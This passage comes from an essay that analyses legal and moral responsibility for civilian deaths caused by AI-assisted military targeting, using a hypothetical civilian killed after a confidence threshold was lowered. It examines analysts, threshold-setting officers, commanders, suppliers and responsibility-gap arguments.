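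ICC prosecutors may be able to make such knowledge easier to prove by warning companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* describes a policy under which prosecutors may contact companies about alleged involvement in cyber-enabled crimes, "putting them on notice". An executive who carried on after such a warning would find it hard to claim ignorance. A company's own rules might also be evidence of which dangers it had foreseen. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) reports that OpenAI, after public criticism, said its systems should not be used to directly facilitate lethal targeting. But companies can change such rules, and breaking them is not a war crime.

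Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that states may depend too much on industry to ensure that military AI is lawful. This dependence could also make convictions harder, because an officer who trusted the supplier's accuracy figures can say he was mistaken about the target, and the supplier can say it trusted the army to check each name. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the resulting "responsibility gap", in which a person relies on an algorithm and no one has the state of mind that the crime requires.

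### Questions no court has decided

Bo wrote in May 2025 that no one had been prosecuted for war crimes over autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems. No court appears to have ruled since then on whether knowing a list's error rate amounts to knowing that one is attacking civilians, or whether a thousand strikes from one list can count as a single attack. No court has convicted a supplier over a targeting system's mistakes.

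The ICC's 2024 arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister Yoav Gallant allege, among other things, that they are responsible as civilian superiors for intentionally directing attacks against civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests the case could let the court examine the use of AI in targeting, if the case survives challenges to jurisdiction and the court can enforce the warrants. The negligence standard for military commanders would not apply. A civilian superior is liable only if he knew of his subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

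The ICCBA, the bar association for lawyers who practise at the court, also urged the prosecutor to explain what the "ordinary course of events" means when an AI tool works as its designers intended but nobody can fully predict its outputs. A scoring system with a known error rate fits that description.

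## Who bears moral responsibility for the errors

Even if a court acquitted everyone involved in killing Christo, some of them might still deserve blame. Moral blame does not depend on the wording of the Rome Statute, and it can extend to people no prosecutor would charge, such as the engineer who decided what the software should treat as suspicious.

### When someone is to blame

A person is usually to blame for a harm only if he had some control over it, knew or could have found out what he was doing, and has no good excuse. Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, applies similar conditions to soldiers who work with AI in *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*. A person is excused if he was coerced, could not have acted differently, or was ignorant. Ignorance is no excuse if he kept himself uninformed, so a commander who refuses to have a target list checked cannot excuse himself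 by saying he didn't know how many civilians were on it.

People can also be responsible without being to blame. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, imagines a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the attempt is risky, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander may have made the right decision, but he is still what Himmelreich calls answerable, meaning that he has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise to the families.

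A person's blame for a harm does not shrink just because others are also to blame. If two men push a third off a roof, each is more than half as guilty as a man who does it alone. So finding the commander at fault for Christo's death does not by itself reduce the analyst's blame. The analyst also has a weak excuse if he says that a colleague would have approved the file had he refused. That may show that refusing would have achieved little, but he still approved it.

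### The people who contributed to Christo's death

Suppose Christo delivered bread to the enemy's base and had no other connection with the enemy. The army watching the town at first struck only people with a machine confidence score of eight or more. It then lowered the threshold to seven, an analyst approved Christo's file in 20 seconds, and a missile killed him.

The people who labelled the training data decided, name by name, who counted as a known fighter. If they included civilian drivers who worked for the enemy's defence ministry, much as Lavender's training data reportedly included ministry employees, the software would give a higher score to a man who often drives to the base. No single label made much difference to Christo, and a clerk who followed a written definition could not have known whom his labels would hurt. He should still have questioned entries that looked wrong, especially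 if he knew what the list was for. Whoever wrote the definition bears more responsibility because that person's choice affected hundreds of labels.

The designers chose which traces the software would count. They could foresee that a delivery man and a soldier leave similar traces, but not which threshold the army would choose. They should have told the officers that a score of seven did not mean a 70 per cent chance that someone was a soldier, described the kinds of civilians likely to score high, and offered to measure precision separately for each score. If they did this and the army ignored it, the army is much more to blame than they are. If they supplied only a number because the customer found it convenient, they share the blame for how officers read it.

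The officer who lowered the threshold had unusually direct control, because a threshold of eight would have kept Christo off the list. He did not know Christo's name, but before lowering the threshold he could and should have had staff check some of the people who scored seven to estimate how many were civilians. If a general ordered the change, the officer should have told the general how many more civilians it would probably expose to attack.

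But the threshold led to deaths because the commander who approved the system let officers treat a marked name as sufficient grounds for a strike. If he had let them use the system only to decide whom to watch, they would have watched Christo because of his score of seven, and within a few days they might well have seen that he was delivering bread. The commander controlled the safeguards and had seen the results of a sample. He should have required a new sample whenever the threshold changed, set a minimum time for each review and given someone the authority to suspend the system.

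Of these people, only the analyst saw Christo's file. He could have saved Christo by rejecting it, but in 20 seconds he could learn little more than Christo's sex, and his superiors had told him he did not need to look further. He should have rejected the file if something in it was plainly wrong, and he should have told his superiors that the reviews were too short to be useful. An analyst who had an hour for each file and chose to spend 20 seconds would be far more to blame.

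If a private company supplied the software, its managers controlled what they promised the army and whether they kept maintaining the product. Managers at a company that keeps adjusting a targeting system can know more about its use than those at a company whose ordinary product an army has adapted, who may learn of it from the newspapers. Cheyne Anderson, a Google engineer, objected to the Israeli army's reported use of Google image software to identify people in Gaza, telling +972 Magazine that such systems "are trained on family photographs". Managers who hear of such a use can no longer claim ignorance. They should say publicly what the software cannot do, and end their support if the army continues that use.

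Political leaders probably never see a score, but they choose the aims of the war and can create the demand for targets that pushes thresholds down. They can also influence how much caution their subordinates think is expected. Early in the Gaza war, according to +972, the Israeli army's spokesman said the emphasis was "on what causes maximum damage". An analyst who hears that has little reason to think his superiors will approve of him rejecting names. Ministers can ask about the error rate and the time spent on each review, and legislators can regulate both. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reports that US senators are trying to regulate the Pentagon's use of AI, but that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians.

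### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible for a death like Christo's. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that with machines that learn, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft is working properly and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow argues that the more a machine makes its own decisions, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it out, and that it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine responsible. But in a just war, he says, somebody must be answerable for each death, partly because the relatives of the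 dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it. He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow concedes that the problem does not arise, at least for now, if a person approves every use of lethal force. On that view there is no gap in Christo's case, because an analyst approved the strike. But a gap may remain if the approval was a formality. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) treats the gap as a central concern about people and machines working together, including in decision support. Christo's case shows how one might appear. The analyst says he had no time to find out who Christo was. The threshold officer says an analyst checked every name. The commander says the list did well when staff tested it, and the designers say they only built a tool for ranking people.

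Most of these excuses fail when compared. The threshold officer cannot rely on the analyst's review if he knows it lasts 20 seconds. The commander cannot rely on a sample of people who scored eight or more to justify strikes on people who scored seven. The excuses are strongest for people who did not know how the rest of the process worked, but the senior officers either knew or could have asked.

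Sparrow's argument also relies on the machine being unpredictable. Nobody can predict which civilians a scoring system will mark as targets, but a representative sample shows roughly how many there will be. A commander with that figure knows more about future mistakes than one who sends out a platoon without knowing whether any of the soldiers will panic.

Some writers deny that even fully autonomous weapons create a gap in moral responsibility. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, argues that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon might unpredictably kill many people are morally responsible for using it, even if they cannot be held legally responsible. Wood (2024) says that in almost all cases somebody is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the more pressing danger is that commanders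 will use such systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. This seems to describe Christo's case better, since many people could be held responsible but each can use the software as an excuse.

Sometimes nobody will be to blame. Suppose the army had checked a sample of the sevens and found that 97 per cent were fighters, the analyst had spent a day on the file, and Christo had still died because a soldier had been using his phone. The same thing could happen after an informant's honest mistake. Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents, but he objects to a way of fighting that typically leaves nobody responsible.

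### Control over a risk

Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control, but denies that commanders lack it. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which he gave a certain order, and would not happen if he did not give it. By this test, the commander of an autonomous weapon does not control whether it bombs a particular group of people, because it might have bombed another group or none. But he controls whether the weapon is deployed, and therefore whether anyone is exposed to the risk.

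To show that this is enough, Himmelreich describes a killer with two victims and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer switches it on and the first victim dies. He had no control over which victim died, but nobody would think this excuses him.

Even the most careful commander controls a risk when he orders an attack, so Himmelreich has shown only that lack of control is no excuse. Whether the commander is to blame also depends on how large the risk was, what he knew about it and why he took it, as Himmelreich recognises. Scoring systems make the first two easier to establish, because somebody can measure the error rate. The officer who sets the threshold also has more control than Himmelreich's commander, because once the software has scored everyone, moving the threshold from eight to seven determines exactly who joins the list.

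### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose another way to close the gap: a person of high standing volunteers beforehand to answer for whatever the machines do. They call this "blank check" responsibility, and later philosophers have described it as a "moral gambit". The person knows that the weapon may do something nobody intended, hopes that it won't, and accepts the blame if it does. The person must agree to this freely and with full information, so an army cannot assign the role to whoever holds a certain rank.

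Its proponents would allow this gamble only with weapons meant not to kill, because with lethal ones the officer would be risking other people's lives. That restriction seems right, and it applies to Christo too. A general's promise to take the blame for killing Christo is no reason to think Christo is a soldier.

If the general uses a scoring system and knows the error rate of a long list, he expects misidentified civilians to die. He cannot be hoping to avoid those deaths, so "gamble" is also the wrong word for much of what he accepts. The promise may have few consequences for him, too. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody for its mistaken drone strike on an aid worker in Kabul.

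Still, the proposal has a practical use. An army could require a named officer to sign for each threshold and to state the evidence he relied on and how many civilians he expected the threshold to endanger. He would then have a good reason to ask for the sample before he signed.

### The army as a group agent

Perhaps the army itself is responsible. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, considers organisations as agents in their own right and looks for the responsible ones among the military and the companies that develop its weapons. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, by contrast, keeps responsibility with individuals but spreads it through the chain of command, where superiors set the limits within which others act.

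The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally important choice, can understand the choice and get evidence about it, and has the control needed to make it. An army meets these conditions better than a crowd does, because it has procedures for reaching decisions, keeps records, and can change its own rules. The clerks, engineers, officers and ministers behind Christo's death, taken together as a group, meet the conditions less well than an army because they never decide anything together.

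The best reason to hold the army responsible is that knowledge may be divided among its members. Suppose an engineer knows that the software treats frequent visits to the base as suspicious, and a supply officer knows that thirty civilians deliver food there. Neither knows enough to foresee Christo's death, but the army could have combined the two facts. Something similar apparently happened before the strike on the school in Minab, when an analyst's note about changes at the site went unseen.

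Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from "systemic" civilian deaths, which result from an army's rules, procedures and training. Crawford thinks that armies often mistake systemic deaths for accidents or blame them on a few bad soldiers, and that military organisations should themselves count as moral agents. An army can investigate a strike, pay compensation or rewrite a procedure even though it cannot feel guilt, which is an obvious objection to treating it as a moral agent.

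A more serious worry is that senior people may use the army's responsibility to hide their own. If the official finding is that "the process failed", the general who designed the process escapes blame. Crawford's point is best treated as a reason to look for the people who made the rules as well as those who followed them.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame often falls on the person nearest the accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, according to Elish, the human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the system, despite having had little control over it.

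Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on readings from another tank, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters, and engineers had designed a control room that misled them.

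The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona is closer to the analyst's situation. Devitt notes that the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also made the safety system less sensitive, because frequent false alarms distracted the drivers. The driver was looking at her phone when the car hit a pedestrian. She was at fault, but researchers have known since the 1940s that people who watch a reliable machine for hours stop paying attention. She faced criminal charges, although the company had made inattention likely.

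An analyst who approves a file in 20 seconds could easily become a crumple zone, because his name is on the approval. Some theories of responsibility might encourage this. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that machines never break the link of human control, because somebody has to start them, and that this person's decision is the last relevant act of will before the harm. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the computer, but the last decision need not be the most important one. The analyst made the last human judgement about Christo, with less information and less time than the people who had already shaped that judgement.

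The evidence from war is more mixed than Elish's metaphor might suggest. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military punished the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground with measures such as reprimands and retraining, but it also punished a general. Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and, according to a book Devitt quotes, never got an answer. After the Kabul strike, nobody took the blame. Armies may be at least as likely to excuse everyone as to make the operator take the blame.

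### "Cooked" operators

Armies sometimes blame unlawful killings on "bad apples", who kill civilians on purpose, or "mad apples", who have broken down under the strain of war. Devitt adds "cooked apples", decent people whose working conditions leave them unable to decide responsibly. These operators may lack the time or information to understand a recommendation, or may understand it but feel unable to reject it. Some stop feeling responsible for anything, while others blame themselves for far more than they controlled and suffer moral injury, a lasting psychological harm.

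B.'s description of himself as "a stamp of approval" fits the first group. Weirich makes the related point that Lavender dulled people's consciences by separating them from the consequences of what they did.

Devitt wants armies to look for these conditions before they use a system in battle. Researchers would interview people who had used it in exercises, asking when they felt free to apply their own judgement and when they stopped feeling responsible. If most analysts said they never felt free to reject a name, the army would know that their approval did not protect anyone. People may misjudge their own part, so interviews cannot settle who was actually responsible, but they are an easy way to find out that a review is not working as a check.

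*Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma for anyone who oversees AI. Software that blocks unsafe options can prevent accidents, but it also reduces the overseer's control and therefore their responsibility. In the paper's experiment, a simulated AI left participants with six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. In targeting, preventing accidents and keeping people responsible conflict less, because an army can automatically block strikes on protected buildings and still leave analysts completely free to reject strikes.

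### Whether taking the job is itself wrong

One could reply that nobody has to take a job approving targets without time to check them. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him because he chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces blame for something a person could not control back to an earlier choice that he did control. An analyst who takes the job knowing that he will have 20 seconds for each name may be to blame in a similar way.

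How fair it is to hold the analyst responsible depends on what he knew and what he risked by refusing. A conscript has little choice when his unit starts using the software. But after three weeks of approving dozens of names a day, he can no longer say that the job took him by surprise. He could ask for a transfer, reject every name he cannot verify, or report the problem to someone outside his unit. Devitt thinks that soldiers should watch for conditions that "cook" them and blow the whistle on systems that magnify harm.

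Some of these choices might bring him a prison sentence or the contempt of his friends. Those risks reduce his blame but do not remove it entirely, because Christo loses his life. If their accounts are right, not all the officers in Gaza were so constrained, since one added people to the tracking system on his own initiative.

Tracing applies even more strongly to senior people. If a junior analyst should have seen that the job was impossible, so should the commander who designed it. The commander had a much better view of the whole process and much less to fear from objecting.

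### Whether the threshold-setter is most to blame

The threshold officer seems the most to blame. He can change the fate of thousands of people with one decision, he can find out roughly how many of them are civilians, and he is not deciding under fire. Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that when machines act too fast for people to follow, commanders can keep responsibility by deciding beforehand, slowly and with expert advice, what the machines may do. Setting a threshold is a decision of this kind.

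British law includes a similar idea. In 2013 the families of soldiers killed in Iraq brought a case against the Ministry of Defence to the UK Supreme Court. The court said it would be easier to find fault with decisions about training and equipment that officials made before deployment, "when there was time to assess the risks to life", than with decisions made in the field. The case concerned an army's duty to its own soldiers, but the reasoning applies equally to the civilians those soldiers might kill.

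In the invented example, whoever lowered the threshold is accountable only for the 5,432 civilians this added, or 70 per cent of the 7,760 on the looser list. The people who adopted the strict list are accountable for the rest, who were already on it. If bad training data had given Christo a score of ten, no plausible change to the threshold would have saved him, and the designers and labellers would bear more of the responsibility.

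The person most to blame is usually whoever controlled both the confidence threshold and what happened to the people who scored above it. In many armies that would be a senior commander. The officer who enters a new threshold may be a captain under pressure from a general to produce more targets, as B. described. The general can also allow marked men to be bombed at home after a 20-second review, a policy the captain cannot change. But a captain who knew the likely result and entered the threshold without objecting is also at fault.

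### What the army owes afterwards

The people who decided to strike Christo have duties after his death even if they were not to blame for it. The first is to find out who he was. An investigator should also record his score, the threshold in force that day and who had set it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with drone swarms in emergencies, recommends keeping logs of what an operator could see when he approved a decision. If the log shows only "approved, 14:32", the analyst looks fully responsible. Recording that he had an untranslated message and a 20-second limit would point investigators to the people who set the limit.

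The next duty is to tell the family why the army thought Christo was a soldier, who accepted that conclusion and what was wrong with it. Sparrow's point about relatives applies to decision-support systems as much as to robots, and relatives who hear only that "the system identified him as a fighter" do not learn who was responsible. The analyst can explain only the file and the threshold officer only the policy, so a proper account needs both of them. The army may have to keep some details secret during a war, but it does not have to hide the fact that he was a civilian.

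Compensation does not depend on blame either, since neither Christo nor the woman in the next flat was liable to be killed. But their families may have no way to enforce a claim. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told a conference that the American military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but a person it wrongly targeted has "no real legal recourse", the Future of Life Institute reports. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that dividing decisions among operators, developers and machines obscures the command responsibility on which victims' right to a remedy has depended. A government can avoid that difficulty by paying compensation for every confirmed error before it settles who was responsible with its officers and suppliers.

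The army also has to decide whether to change the threshold. One mistake is little reason to change it, because an army that accepted a 10 per cent error rate expected mistakes. Suppose investigators pick 50 strikes at random and identify the dead. At the accepted rate, they would expect to find about five misidentified civilians. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding twelve or more at that rate is about 1 in 300. Investigators who find twelve should therefore assume the real rate is higher than 10 per cent. The selection must be random because investigating only strikes that provoked complaints would overstate the rate.

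Even a single error can reveal a flaw that affects others. If Christo's deliveries raised his score, the same thing has probably happened to everyone else who supplies the base, and the army should stop striking them until it has other evidence against them. It should also correct his entry in the data and review its other strikes on people who scored seven, because Christo is unlikely to have been the only civilian among them.
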